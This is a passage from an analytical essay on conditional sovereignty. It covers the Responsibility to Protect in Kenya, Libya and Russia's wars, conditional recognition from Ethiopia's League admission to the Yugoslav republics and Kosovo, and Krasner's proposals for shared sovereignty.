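A government that openly commits genocide may face no coercion, because the leaders said in 2005 only that they were prepared to act, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action. A state that has committed none of the four crimes can still face coercion, since Chapter VII covers any threat to the peace. The 2005 commitment gave the Council no new legal power. The Council had found threats to the peace in essentially internal crises well before then, as the commission noted of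 Somalia.

The change was political, in that every government accepted in writing that mass atrocities inside a state are the business of other states, so none can easily call them a domestic matter. The United Nations describes this as a political commitment that rests on existing legal duties and "reinforces sovereignty". The commission had likewise insisted on "no transfer or dilution of state sovereignty".

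These assurances are right about recognition, which the text leaves untouched. But they are too reassuring about coercion, because a government bombed with the Council's approval has lost an immunity that the Charter normally gives it. The text is best read as giving the Council an agreed reason to remove that immunity, without obliging it to do so. A weak state's protection therefore depends on the Council's decision, and the state's conduct matters only so far as it influences that decision.

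### Kenya, 2008

After Kenya's December 2007 election, President Mwai Kibaki claimed victory and his rival, Raila Odinga, accused him of fraud. Ethnic attacks and police shootings killed more than 1,100 people over the following two months and drove over 300,000 from their homes. Kibaki's government was reluctant to let outsiders mediate, but in January it accepted an African Union panel under Annan, who had left the UN a year earlier. On 28 February the rivals agreed to share power, with Odinga as prime minister, and the worst of the violence ended.

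Kenya has become the standard example of the doctrine working without force. Secretary-General António Guterres counted the mediation there as a success in his 2025 report on the doctrine, according to allAfrica's *A Growing Gap Between Principle and Implementation*.

The mediation in Kenya was a diplomatic success but a weak test of conditional sovereignty. The Council supported the talks without finding that Kenya was manifestly failing, and Kenya never lost its immunity from force. Its government consented to the mediation, which any state could have done before 2005. The doctrine may have helped by leading diplomats to treat a disputed election early on as a possible prelude to crimes against humanity. But the mediators also benefited from donors' threats to cut aid and ban obstructive politicians from travelling, and from both rivals' interest in saving the economy they hoped to govern.

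The outcome was weaker on accountability. The International Criminal Court took up cases against six prominent Kenyans, including two who won election as president and deputy president in 2013, but every case had collapsed by 2016.

### Libya, 2011

In February 2011 Libyan security forces fired on protesters, and an uprising spread from Benghazi in the east. In its first response, Resolution 1970, the Security Council unanimously recalled the authorities' responsibility to protect their population, imposed an arms embargo, sanctioned the leadership, and referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Muammar Gaddafi's forces nevertheless recovered most of the territory they had lost. By mid-March they were approaching Benghazi, and he had promised to show the rebels there no mercy. The Arab League had by then asked for a no-fly zone.

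On 17 March the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none. Russia, China, Brazil, Germany and India abstained (Inter Press Service, *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?*, 2025). The resolution authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack. The Council had never before authorised force to protect civilians against the will of a functioning government.

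The resolution excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form" anywhere in Libya, contrary to the Inter Press Service's claim that the broad wording left NATO powers free to send in troops. But the resolution was ambiguous about how far the air campaign could go. Strikes on columns advancing towards Benghazi plainly protected civilians. Over the following months NATO also hit command centres and supported rebel attacks on towns that Gaddafi held, while France and Qatar sent the rebels weapons. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO ended its campaign in October, eleven days after rebels captured and killed him.

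NATO's defenders can argue that civilians would have remained in danger for as long as Gaddafi commanded an army. The commission had ruled out overthrowing a regime as an objective, but it accepted that interveners might have to disable a regime's capacity to harm its own people. The two are hard to separate in a civil war, because a government without that capacity will not last long.

Still, the campaign went beyond what the abstaining states had agreed to tolerate. In April, Gaddafi accepted an African Union plan for a ceasefire and a political transition, though his forces kept fighting. The rebels rejected the plan because it did not require him to leave. The intervening powers did not press them, though they could have made further air support depend on serious talks. A force whose only aim was to protect civilians would also have worried more about the residents of Sirte, Gaddafi's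 home town, as the rebels bombarded it.

The Council could not easily change the course of the intervention. Its authorization had no end date, so ending it required a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia and China, which could have blocked the intervention in March, could only object to it by June.

Gaddafi's fall left Libya with dozens of militias and no international force to disarm them. Fighters and weapons spread to Mali and other countries. A second civil war began in 2014, and the ceasefire of 2020 left the country split between rival authorities in the east and west. The commission had insisted on a "responsibility to rebuild" after any intervention, but the leaders at the 2005 World Summit didn't assign that task to anyone.

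A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the government had not verified the threat to Benghazi's civilians and had let a limited intervention drift into regime change. The second finding is hard to dispute. The first is harder to judge, because when an intervention comes in time, nobody can show how many people would have died without it. The intervention may well have prevented a massacre in Benghazi. Even so, the outcome counts heavily against the planners, who put far more thought into the bombing than into how Libya would be governed afterward.

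### Brazil's repair

Brazil, one of the five states that abstained, tried to preserve the principle without accepting Libya as a precedent for its use. In November 2011 it circulated a paper at the UN on "responsibility while protecting", an idea that President Dilma Rousseff had announced in September. Brazil wanted states to exhaust peaceful means and analyse the likely consequences before the Council authorised force. Under its proposal, any operation should stay within the letter and spirit of its mandate and cause as little violence as possible. The Council should also monitor how states interpreted its resolutions while carrying them out.

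Much of this restored criteria from the commission's list that the leaders had left out in 2005, including last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects of success. Monitoring was more original, and it addressed the central problem in Libya, where the states that had won the vote then interpreted its terms for themselves.

Western governments objected mainly to the order of steps. If diplomats must try each peaceful measure in turn, a government bent on massacre can use the time to finish it. Brazil conceded in 2012 that the sequence should be logical rather than chronological, and then gradually stopped promoting the idea. The objection does not apply to Brazil's call for monitoring, since regular reports to the Council would not delay a rescue. But monitoring would have subjected intervening powers to closer control, which they had little reason to want.

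### Russia's protection claims

Russia has used the language of protection three times to justify force against a neighbour, each time without the Council's authority.

In August 2008, after Georgia attacked the breakaway region of South Ossetia, Russian leaders accused it of genocide and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov spoke of Russia's responsibility to protect. Officials at first claimed about 2,000 civilian deaths, but Russian investigators later put the number at 162. A fact-finding mission for the European Union found that Georgia's attack had no justification in international law. It also found the accusation of genocide unfounded, and judged that much of Russia's advance into Georgia went far beyond defence.

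In March 2014 Vladimir Putin asked his parliament for permission to use troops in Ukraine, citing a threat to the lives of Russian citizens and "compatriots". Russia annexed Crimea within three weeks. The General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

When Putin launched the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he said its purpose was to protect people from genocide by the government in Kyiv, though his formal legal argument was self-defence. Three weeks later, the International Court of Justice said it had seen no evidence for the claim of genocide. It ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its operations, but Russia ignored the order.

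None of these claims fits any version of the doctrine. The commission had treated the rescue of a state's own nationals as a matter of existing self-defence law, and had said that force aimed at changing borders "cannot be justified". The 2005 text requires a decision by the Council, where Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto.

Russia's defenders point out that NATO had no such decision in 1999 either. The comparison shows that the West has been inconsistent about who may decide, but it doesn't show that Ukraine was committing genocide. The three wars also weaken the common charge that the Responsibility to Protect gives powerful states a pretext for war. Russia had pretexts without it, and the 2005 text gave other governments clear grounds for rejecting them. But the text did not stop Russian forces, because Russia could veto any enforcement.

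### Where states stand

The 2005 agreement only partly lasted. In 2021, the Assembly voted to make the principle a regular item on its agenda, with 115 states in favour, 15 against and 28 abstaining. Russia, China, Cuba and Indonesia were among the opponents, although Indonesia said it objected to the procedure, not the principle.

States now discuss the responsibility to protect every year. Speakers at the 2025 debate represented 99 countries, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2025 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2025). They had received a twentieth-anniversary report in which UN Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged that atrocity crimes had increased despite better knowledge of the warning signs. According to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025), he told the Assembly that responses were often late or "undermined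 by double standards".

Two permanent members of the Council attacked the principle in the same debate. Russia's delegate called it an instrument of "the collective West" and condemned the Libyan campaign as aggression, the Inter Press Service reports. The American delegate said the principle "opens the door to selective, politicized action" and that the United States would not subordinate its sovereignty to shifting norms. He still thought each state should protect its own population from the four crimes, a position that accepts most of paragraph 138 but little of paragraph 139. Ghana's delegate, speaking for a much weaker state, listed Libya among the doctrine's failures but wanted to improve the doctrine rather than drop it.

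The next debate, in July 2026, followed a report in which Guterres asked governments to build prevention into ordinary policy instead of waiting for a crisis. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of speakers reaffirmed the two paragraphs. The Global Centre campaigns for the principle, but the United Nations' *Responsibility to Protect Begins at Home, Speakers Tell General Assembly* also records broad support. Indonesia, which had voted no in 2021, said safeguarding the principle would restore trust in international cooperation.

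This support is sincere enough, but most of it concerns prevention at home, which does not threaten any government's immunity. The same is true of two 2025 resolutions listed in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UNGA Resolutions R2P 22 December 2025* (2025). In the passages quoted there, the General Assembly repeats that each state must protect its own people but does not mention what happens if a state refuses.

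The sharpest complaints in 2026 were about selectivity. By the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's count, twenty speakers, on behalf of 68 states, raised Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory. Many of them asked for the same standard everywhere, as Annan had in 1999. Cuba's delegate went further and objected that no clear criteria settle who decides when the principle applies. He was only half right, because paragraph 139 names the Council but gives it no criteria for choosing between one atrocity and another. His example, the American blockade of Cuba, is a poor one because the Council never authorised it.

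Reformers have concentrated on the veto. France and Mexico ask the permanent members to give it up voluntarily in cases of mass atrocity, and Mexico's delegate told the Assembly that 118 states now support the proposal. But a voluntary limit works only if the states that hold the veto observe it, and the version the commission proposed in 2001 exempted cases involving their vital interests. Myanmar's delegate said that more than 8,000 people had died and over 3.7 million had fled their homes since the military coup of 2021. He asked for a Chapter VII resolution, which Russia, China or the United States could block alone.

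## Recognition and membership granted on conditions

Under the Responsibility to Protect, a state keeps its recognition even if its government commits genocide. But governments have made recognition or membership itself depend on a test for new states, and for old ones that Europeans regarded as outsiders.

### The standard of civilization

In the nineteenth century, European governments and jurists sorted the world's peoples by a "standard of civilization". According to *The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States*, this standard had a religious and cultural core but also covered how a state governed. It required a state to control its whole territory, run reliable courts, protect foreigners and their property, and keep its treaties. A ruler who met only some of these requirements might sign treaties as a sovereign but remain outside what jurists called the "family of nations".

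A state that fell short usually lost one of its powers of government. In Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire, Europeans accused of crimes went before their own consuls instead of local judges. Japan ended this by writing legal codes on European models and persuading Britain to sign a new treaty in 1894. The consular courts there closed in 1899, some forty years after Japan had accepted them. The powers declared in 1856 that the Ottoman Empire shared in the public law of Europe, but they kept their consular courts there and gave them up by treaty only in 1923, after Turkish nationalists had won a war.

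The governments that judged these reforms also benefited when the reforms fell short, because consular courts and the low tariffs that often came with them suited European merchants. Japan's new legal codes helped its case, but so did its growing army and navy, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

### Minority rights in the Balkans

From 1832 the great powers applied a narrower condition in south-eastern Europe, recognising states only if they accepted rights for minorities. Krasner traces this practice from Greece through Romania, Bulgaria, Montenegro and Serbia to Albania in 1913. He attributes it partly to humanitarian feeling. William Gladstone's pamphlet on Turkish repression in Bulgaria helped return him to office as British prime minister in 1880, and Jewish groups in western Europe and the United States lobbied over anti-Semitism in Romania. But Krasner gives most weight to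 the powers' fear that ethnic conflict in the Balkans would draw them into war, as it eventually did.

The Treaty of Berlin of 1878 made recognition of Romania depend on equal civil and political rights for people of every religion, at a time when most Romanian Jews were not citizens. Romania's government resisted. In 1879 parliament removed the religious bar to citizenship from the constitution and naturalised nearly 900 Jewish war veterans as a group, but it required an individual act of parliament for almost everyone else. This met the wording of the condition but defeated its purpose. Germany, Britain and France still recognised Romania in February 1880. Bismarck, the German chancellor, had withheld recognition largely to make Romania buy out German investors in its troubled railways, and he granted it once Romania agreed. Most Romanian Jews had to wait for citizenship until after the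 First World War.

### Ethiopia's admission to the League

Ethiopia, which Europeans usually called Abyssinia, had an ancient Christian church and an army that had beaten Italy at Adwa in 1896. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's absolute independence. But provincial lords held much of the power outside the capital, and slave raiders devastated whole regions and sometimes crossed into British colonies. In 1919 American planners assumed that Ethiopia had no place in the future League of Nations.

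The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, opened membership to any "fully self-governing" state that two-thirds of the Assembly would accept. The applicant had to give "effective guarantees" that it sincerely meant to keep its international obligations. To apply these conditions, a League committee adopted a questionnaire from the French delegate René Viviani. It asked whether the application was in order, who had recognised the government, whether the country had a stable government and settled frontiers, whether it was fully self-governing, and how it had acted on its international obligations and armaments. It did not ask how far the government's authority actually extended.

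Ethiopia's regent, Ras Tafari, later Emperor Haile Selassie, applied to join the League of Nations on 1 August 1923. Campaigners against slavery had been calling for League commissioners to supervise his country, and membership offered some protection against that. Others saw membership as a way to put pressure on Ethiopia; a few days before the application, a British member of parliament asked whether the government would propose Ethiopia for membership so that the League could press it to end slaveholding (Hansard, 1923).

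The three powers with colonies bordering Ethiopia each weighed its admission to the League of Nations separately. France wanted a prosperous Ethiopia because Ethiopian trade ran through the French port of Djibouti. Italy initially opposed admission but changed its position, partly because it needed French support in a dispute over Corfu. British officials doubted that Ethiopia's central government could control its provinces, and the Foreign Office wanted the application refused "delicately". But its instructions reached the British delegate in Geneva too late, when a public refusal would have offended Ethiopia, the smaller states and many British voters.

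A subcommittee found that Ethiopia had a stable government and well-defined frontiers. It called the country fully self-governing but admitted that it could not tell how well the government controlled the remote provinces. A draft also said that Ethiopia had not always kept its commitments, but the subcommittee softened this after Ethiopia complained. When the Swiss delegate asked for further inquiry, others answered that membership would help the government reform.

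To join the League of Nations, Ethiopia signed a declaration, printed in Hansard, in which it made three promises. It would work to suppress slavery completely, follow the existing rules on arms imports, and give the League's Council information on request and "take into consideration" the Council's recommendations on these duties. A report to New Zealand's parliament, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records that the last opposition ended only when the Ethiopian delegates signed. The Assembly then admitted Ethiopia unanimously.

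*The League of Nations, Ethiopia, and the Making of States* aptly calls this admission "on credit". The Assembly overlooked the doubts about capacity in return for promises of reform. The promises came with a standard and an assessor, but no threshold and no penalty beyond a recommendation from the Council. A separate article of the Covenant allowed the expulsion of a member that broke its obligations, if the Council's other members agreed.

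For twelve years, no League member proposed that the Council make any recommendation to Ethiopia under the declaration. Membership had some value for Ethiopia during this period. When Britain and Italy agreed in 1925 to support each other's demands for a dam and a railway in Ethiopia, Ras Tafari protested to every member of the League. Both governments had to state publicly that they intended no coercion and that Ethiopia could refuse.

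### Italy's case for invasion

In December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at Walwal, a group of wells near the undemarcated frontier of Italian Somaliland. Ethiopia asked for arbitration under the two countries' 1928 treaty of friendship. Italy first demanded apologies and compensation, then agreed to arbitrate, and shipped troops to East Africa throughout. On 3 September 1935 the arbitrators, two of them appointed by Italy, unanimously held neither government responsible.

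The next day Italy gave the Council a long memorandum on Ethiopia's failings. The League's reports, collected in *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (Canada, Secretary of State for External Affairs, 1936), group the complaints under three heads: insecure frontiers, broken promises on slavery and arms, and internal disorder that prevented Ethiopia from honouring its treaties with foreigners. The Italian representative argued that a state that no longer had a stable government, an effective administration and well-defined frontiers could not remain a member. He added that Italy's "dignity as a civilised nation" would suffer if it went on debating with Ethiopia as an equal.

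The Council appointed a committee of five states to look for a settlement. The committee's plan would have placed foreign advisers over Ethiopia's police, finances, economic development and other public services. The Council would have appointed the principal advisers with the emperor's agreement and reviewed the scheme after five years. Ethiopia accepted the plan as a basis for negotiation, but Italy rejected it. The Italian delegate objected that it left the army under the emperor's control and that Ethiopia "is not, and never will be" able to govern its subject peoples properly. This objection went beyond accusing Ethiopia of breaking a condition, since on the Italian view no reform would have been enough.

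Italian troops invaded on 3 October. Two days later a committee of every Council member except the two parties answered the memorandum. It conceded that the League's own slavery experts had found comparatively little real progress, but thought the emperor had done all he could. It saw no more disorder than in 1923, when the governments that supported Ethiopia's admission knew about its internal condition. Italy had cited Ethiopia's 1923 declaration against it, but the committee held that only the Council could examine a breach of Ethiopia's undertakings, and noted that Italy had never brought one before it.

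On 7 October the Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, and the Assembly agreed, with Italy, Austria and Hungary dissenting. Sanctions took effect on 18 November, according to TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*. League members stopped arms sales and loans to Italy, refused Italian goods and withheld some exports, but not oil. In December the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia. The plan collapsed when newspapers published it. Italian forces took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions in July. By 1938 Britain and France had recognised the conquest.

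### Cause or pretext

The dates are strong evidence against the idea that Ethiopia lost its protection because it broke its promises. Mussolini ordered preparations for the total conquest of Ethiopia in December 1934, eight months before his government raised those promises with the League. Italy never asked the Council for a recommendation or moved to expel Ethiopia. It also rejected a plan for foreign advisers to work on the abuses it complained about.

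*Empire des Nègres Blancs* (Parfitt, 2011) disputes the usual story that Ethiopia fell because states failed to enforce the law, and raises the possibility that the annexation followed from actions that interwar law allowed. The League's practice gives this argument some support. The League declared its members equal, but it also ran mandates, in which advanced states governed peoples it considered unready to govern themselves, and its plan for Ethiopia borrowed heavily from them. However, the Covenant forbade members to go to war over a grievance until they had tried a peaceful procedure and waited three months after the result, even if the grievance was against a badly governed state. Italy attacked one month after the Walwal award and before the Council had reported on the wider dispute.

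A weaker version of Parfitt's argument is more convincing. By singling Ethiopia out for special promises, the League gave the country's enemies a ready-made charge against it. Shortly before the invasion, William Davison, a Conservative member of parliament, asked Hoare whether Ethiopia had not forfeited its rights by failing to end slavery. Hoare replied, correctly in law, that this was for the League as a whole to judge, but the question shows that the charge seemed plausible outside Italy. Britain and France wanted to keep Italy as an ally against Germany, and Ethiopia's poor record made it easier for them to defend a compromise at its expense.

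So the conditions gave Italy a pretext. But without the promises, Ethiopia might not have been admitted to the League, and it would have had even fewer rights to invoke against Italy. Its status outlasted the occupation. Britain withdrew its recognition of the conquest in 1940, the emperor returned in 1941, and Ethiopia became a founding member of the United Nations.

### The Yugoslav republics

In 1991 the European Community, the twelve-member forerunner of the European Union, tried a more orderly procedure. Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence from Yugoslavia, and Serb forces and the Yugoslav army were fighting Croatia for territory. According to Refworld's *State Succession to the Immovable Assets of Former Yugoslavia*, the Community opened a peace conference in August and set up an arbitration commission. Robert Badinter, president of France's constitutional council, chaired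 the commission, and its other four members also came from constitutional courts.

In November the Badinter Commission declared that Yugoslavia was in the process of dissolution. *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* (1992) sees "little originality" in this conclusion, but it mattered because it changed the question. Until then the question had been whether republics could secede from an existing state, and now it was which new states would replace it.

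On 16 December the Community's foreign ministers adopted guidelines for recognising new states in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Applicants had to:

1. respect the UN Charter and Europe's existing commitments on democracy, human rights and the rule of law;
2. guarantee the rights of ethnic and national minorities;
3. treat all frontiers as inviolable unless the parties agreed to change them;
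4. accept existing commitments on disarmament and nuclear weapons;
5. settle disputes over the succession by agreement or arbitration.

The Yugoslav republics also had to accept a draft settlement by Lord Carrington, who chaired the peace conference. According to Krasner, it would give any minority that formed a local majority its own legislature, regional police, courts and schools. Each republic would nominate one judge to a new human rights court. The Community's members would nominate judges from European states, one more than the republics' total, so outsiders would hold the majority. At Greece's insistence, the ministers added that an applicant must have no territorial claims on a Community member and must not use a name that implied one. This was aimed at Macedonia, which shares its name with a Greek region.

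Each Yugoslav republic had a week to apply. The Badinter Commission would then give its advice, and the European Community would act on 15 January 1992. Germany announced on 23 December, before the commission had given its advice, that it was recognising Slovenia and Croatia.

| Republic | Badinter Commission's finding, 11 January 1992 | What the Community's members did |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Met the conditions | Recognised it on 15 January 1992 |
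| Croatia | Met them, except that its law did not fully provide the special status for minorities | Recognised it on 15 January 1992 |
| Macedonia | Met them, and its name implied no territorial claim | Withheld recognition; six members granted it in December 1993 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Had not fully shown that its people wanted independence; a referendum might do so | Recognised it on 6 April 1992, after a referendum |

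Only Slovenia's case followed the procedure as intended. Croatia's president promised to supply what was missing from the minority law, and the Community recognized Croatia on the strength of that promise. Croatia amended the law in May. In July the Badinter Commission judged that it satisfied general international law, although it still fell short of the draft settlement in places. In 1995 Croatia recaptured most of the territory that Serb rebels held, and most of the Serbs there fled. Croatia then suspended the special status, and the Community could not withhold recognition in response because it had already granted it.

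Macedonia amended its constitution in early January 1992 to state that it had no territorial claims on its neighbours, but Greece still would not accept the name. In June the Community's leaders offered recognition only under a name that did not include "Macedonia". The country joined the United Nations in 1993 under a provisional title and settled the dispute in 2018 by agreeing to become North Macedonia. It had passed a legal test on the exact point in dispute, but this made little difference because Greece, a member of the Community, disagreed with the result.

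Bosnia held the referendum that the Badinter Commission had suggested. About 64 percent of voters turned out, and nearly all of them chose independence. But most Serbs, who made up almost a third of the population, stayed away at their leaders' urging. The vote therefore showed that a clear majority of citizens wanted independence but that one of Bosnia's three main peoples rejected the new state. War spread as other states recognized Bosnia, and within months Serb forces held well over half the country. Bosnia joined the United Nations in May, but it was still under the arms embargo that the Security Council had imposed on all of Yugoslavia, and statehood brought it very little protection.

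Carrington warned in December that early recognition of Croatia could wreck his conference and set off a war in Bosnia. Once Slovenia and Croatia had left, Bosnia's government had to choose between independence and a Yugoslavia dominated by Serbia. The German government replied that months of restraint had not stopped the attacks on Croatia, and a ceasefire there did largely hold from January. Serb leaders in Bosnia had been arming and setting up their own regions since 1991, so delaying recognition might not have prevented the war. But with early recognition, the Community gave up its best means of getting all the republics to settle together.

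The Community never promised to follow legal advice. The guidelines made recognition subject to "political realities", and the Badinter Commission itself accepted that states recognise others at their discretion. In Opinion 10, reprinted by TU Dresden, the Commission found that even the Yugoslavia formed by Serbia and Montenegro was a new state that needed recognition under the guidelines. Most members of what had become the European Union recognised it only in 1996. The guidelines did change some laws, notably Croatia's and Macedonia's, but they had much less influence on which republics the Community recognised and when.

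### Standards before status in Kosovo

Kosovo's Albanian leaders also asked the Community for recognition in December 1991. Kosovo had been a province of Serbia, not a republic, so the Community did not refer the request to the Badinter Commission. The Albanians had pursued independence peacefully, and their failure to get a hearing later strengthened those who favoured armed revolt.

After NATO's war of 1999 the United Nations took over the administration of Kosovo, while Security Council Resolution 1244 reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and left Kosovo's final status open. In 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, announced a policy of "standards before status". Kosovo had to make progress in eight areas before anyone would discuss independence:

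1. democratic institutions;
2. the rule of law;
3. freedom of movement;
4. the return of refugees and the rights of minorities;
5. the economy;
6. property rights;
7. dialogue with Belgrade;
8. the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas.

Kosovo's politicians controlled only part of this. The UN mission kept final authority over the police and courts, and investors stayed away partly because nobody knew what country Kosovo would belong to. The Serbian government, which opposed independence, could hold back from dialogue, and in 2004 it urged Kosovo's Serbs to boycott elections. It thus had some power to make Kosovo fail the test.

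In March 2004, after reports blamed Serbs for the drowning of three Albanian boys, Albanian crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died in two days, about 4,000 fled their homes, and rioters burned Serb churches and monasteries. Albanians in Kosovo had failed the standard that mattered most to outsiders, so under the policy, talks on status should have been delayed.

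The UN Secretary-General asked a Norwegian diplomat, Kai Eide, to review its policy in Kosovo, and in 2004 Eide advised dropping a long list of standards that no longer seemed credible. His second report, in October 2005, found that Kosovo had built institutions quickly but that its courts and police were weak, corruption was widespread and relations between Albanians and Serbs were grim. He still recommended that talks begin, because he thought there would never be a good moment and that further delay would achieve little. The Security Council agreed within weeks.

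Serbs could reasonably conclude that rioting had worked. Eide's defenders could reply that uncertainty over Kosovo's status was feeding the anger and holding back the economy, so the policy of requiring standards before status made those standards harder to meet. Both can be true, because the riots frightened governments into moving, but Eide's reasons for abandoning that sequence would have been good without them. Still, the safety of minorities was a reasonable demand in itself, and Kosovo's Albanian majority could have met it much better than it did.

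Martti Ahtisaari, a former Finnish president, led the talks. When Serbia and Kosovo could not agree, he proposed in 2007 that Kosovo become independent under international supervision. Serbs would get guaranteed seats in parliament, municipalities with wide powers, and protection for their religious sites. An international representative could annul laws and remove officials who broke the settlement. Russia would not let the Security Council approve the plan, so Kosovo declared independence in February 2008 and promised to carry out Ahtisaari's terms. The United States and most EU members recognised the new state, but Serbia, Russia, China and five EU members did not.

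In September 2012 a group of 25 states that supported Kosovo's independence judged that Kosovo had broadly carried out the plan. They then ended the supervision and soon closed the international representative's office, although Belgrade still had more authority than Pristina among Serbs in the north. Giving up the supervisors' powers over Kosovo's government did not bring Kosovo a seat at the United Nations, because Russia could block its admission.

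### The theory of earned sovereignty

American lawyers and former diplomats developed the idea of earned sovereignty largely in response to Kosovo. In 2003 James Hooper and Paul Williams described a process with three basic elements. A territory first shares the powers of government with the state it wants to leave or with an international body. They call this shared sovereignty, a looser use of the phrase than Krasner's. The territory builds institutions during this period, and then a referendum or negotiation settles its final status. A settlement can also hand over powers in phases, make each transfer depend on standards such as the protection of minorities, or limit what the new state may do after independence, for instance by barring it from joining a neighbour.

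The best case for conditional recognition starts from the clash between a state's claim to territorial integrity and a people's claim to self-determination. If each side treats its claim as all or nothing, they can settle the matter only by fighting. A staged process gives the state time to adjust and the people seeking independence a reason to wait. It also gives the new majority a strong reason to treat its own minorities well, at the one moment when outsiders can reward it for doing so.

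Montenegro is an example of recognition granted on conditions. In 2002 the European Union persuaded it to stay in a loose union with Serbia, on terms that allowed a referendum after three years. The EU then required 55 percent of the vote for independence, with a turnout of at least half. In May 2006, 55.5 percent voted to leave, about 2,000 votes more than the threshold. Serbia accepted the result, and the EU recognised Montenegro in June.

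Critics of American nation-building, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2006), object that under the theory a territory must regain the "good graces" of the intervening power, which decides when it has done enough. They quote Hooper and Williams as accepting that the sharing of power "may be indefinite" and depend on conditions instead of a timetable. The theory deals mainly with territories that want to leave an existing state, though the critics make it sound like a plan for occupying failed ones. The critics are right about open-ended conditions, however. A territory that can never be sure what will satisfy its assessor has little reason to make difficult reforms, and an assessor that wants to stay can always find another shortcoming.

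Earned sovereignty also revives the test of readiness that the General Assembly rejected for colonies in 1960. Its defenders can answer that colonial powers were judging whether distant peoples could run their own affairs, while Kosovo had a minority that might not survive its neighbours' independence. That is a strong reason for conditions on minority rights, but a much weaker one for making a people wait until its economy or civil service improves.

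### How often the decision followed the test

In eight decisions, a clear test can be compared with the outcome. Two of them, the recognition of Slovenia and of Montenegro, plainly followed the test. The recognition of Bosnia did too, if the referendum is accepted as proof of consent. In four others, governments admitted or recognised an applicant whose compliance was incomplete or in serious doubt: Romania in 1880, Ethiopia in 1923, Croatia in 1992 and Kosovo in 2008. Macedonia was the only applicant that met the test and was refused recognition.

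These are well-known disputes, not a representative sample, and the count leaves out peoples who were never assessed, such as Kosovo's Albanians in 1991. Still, most of the departures favoured the applicant. The conditions seldom kept out a state that powerful governments wanted to admit. Their weakness was that applicants could not rely on them, since Macedonia met them without securing recognition and Croatia faced no penalty for failing them.

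Unlike most of the other tests, Montenegro's had a numerical threshold, which the EU announced before the vote, and Montenegrins could meet it without help from anyone who wanted them to fail. Serbia had also agreed in advance to let them hold the referendum. Much of this would be hard to copy for standards such as honest courts or fair treatment of minorities, where someone has to judge how much is enough.

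## Shared sovereignty

Krasner has a general explanation for broken promises like the one Croatia made to its Serbs. The leaders of a would-be state accept conditions because they won't get a state otherwise, and afterwards they keep only the promises that have enough support at home. Shared sovereignty is his attempt to design a promise that lasts, for states that are already recognized. The government signs an agreement that gives outsiders part of the decision-making power inside one of its own institutions, such as a court or a central bank.

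### Why aid and temporary rule fall short

Krasner argues that the usual remedies for bad government assume a state will soon manage on its own, which for many countries is "little more than wishful thinking". Foreign aid can train police and judges, but he finds no systematic evidence that it makes a decisive difference. Temporary international administration gives outsiders real power, but local politicians know it will end. In Bosnia and Kosovo, they had to plan how to stay in power after the foreigners left, and the safest way was to keep their own ethnic supporters happy.

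Rulers of badly governed states also have little reason to bargain with their own people. Krasner (2005) points out in *Building Democracy After Conflict* that borders are now fixed, states are seldom destroyed by force, and a government can live on foreign aid and exports of raw materials. A ruler who needed taxes to survive a war would have to offer taxpayers something in return, but one who has oil revenue and does not fear conquest can ignore them. On this view, the protection that weak states gained after 1945 contributes to their bad government. Krasner (2004) wrote in *Sharing Sovereignty* that recognition and non-intervention "no longer work" for collapsed and poorly governed countries.

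### The contract

His legal argument is that a recognised state may make treaties, so it may make one that lets outsiders exercise authority inside its borders. It uses its international legal sovereignty to give up some of its Westphalian sovereignty, in the hope of improving its domestic sovereignty. No foreign body has to declare that the state has failed, because the government decides that it needs help. The arrangement also has no fixed end, so local politicians cannot simply wait for the foreigners to leave.

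Krasner's clearest working example is the Special Court for Sierra Leone, which Sierra Leone and the United Nations set up by treaty in 2002 to try war crimes. The UN Secretary-General appointed the prosecutor, two of the three judges in each trial chamber and three of the five appeal judges. The court had primacy over the country's own courts.

He proposed going further with oil. A government and the World Bank would create a trust in a rich country with reliable courts, and each would appoint half of its directors. Oil companies would pay all the revenue into the trust's account, and no money would leave unless a majority of the directors approved. A large part would have to go to social programmes, although the government could choose between, say, schools and hospitals. He also suggested that governments choose some central bank governors jointly with the International Monetary Fund (IMF),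 and some commercial court judges jointly with a body such as the European Union.

Some rulers might sign out of foresight, but Krasner also described incentives for those who wouldn't. A leader whose country has suffered hyperinflation may want to show voters that he no longer controls the central bank. Donors may require an agreement before giving more aid. For oil, he suggested that rich democracies ban imports from any new project without a trust, so that rulers would have to accept one and receive some of the money or get none.

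### Agreements that enforce themselves

No court stands above states to enforce such a contract. Krasner therefore argues that it will last only if it is a "self-enforcing equilibrium", meaning that everyone with the power to wreck it expects to do worse by doing so. A deal that suits both sides when they sign it will fail if one of them later finds a better alternative.

The Ottoman Empire is his main historical example. It could not pay its foreign debts in 1875, and in 1881 it agreed to a Council of the Public Debt, with members chosen by its foreign creditors. The council collected the revenue from the salt and tobacco monopolies and from taxes on stamps and spirits. The government disliked the council, but without it the empire could not have borrowed abroad, and the lenders would have lost their best assurance of repayment. Duruigbo (2015), in *Nunc Dimittis or Chief Cornerstone*, writes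 that the council came to control more than a quarter of the empire's revenue and to employ more people than the finance ministry.

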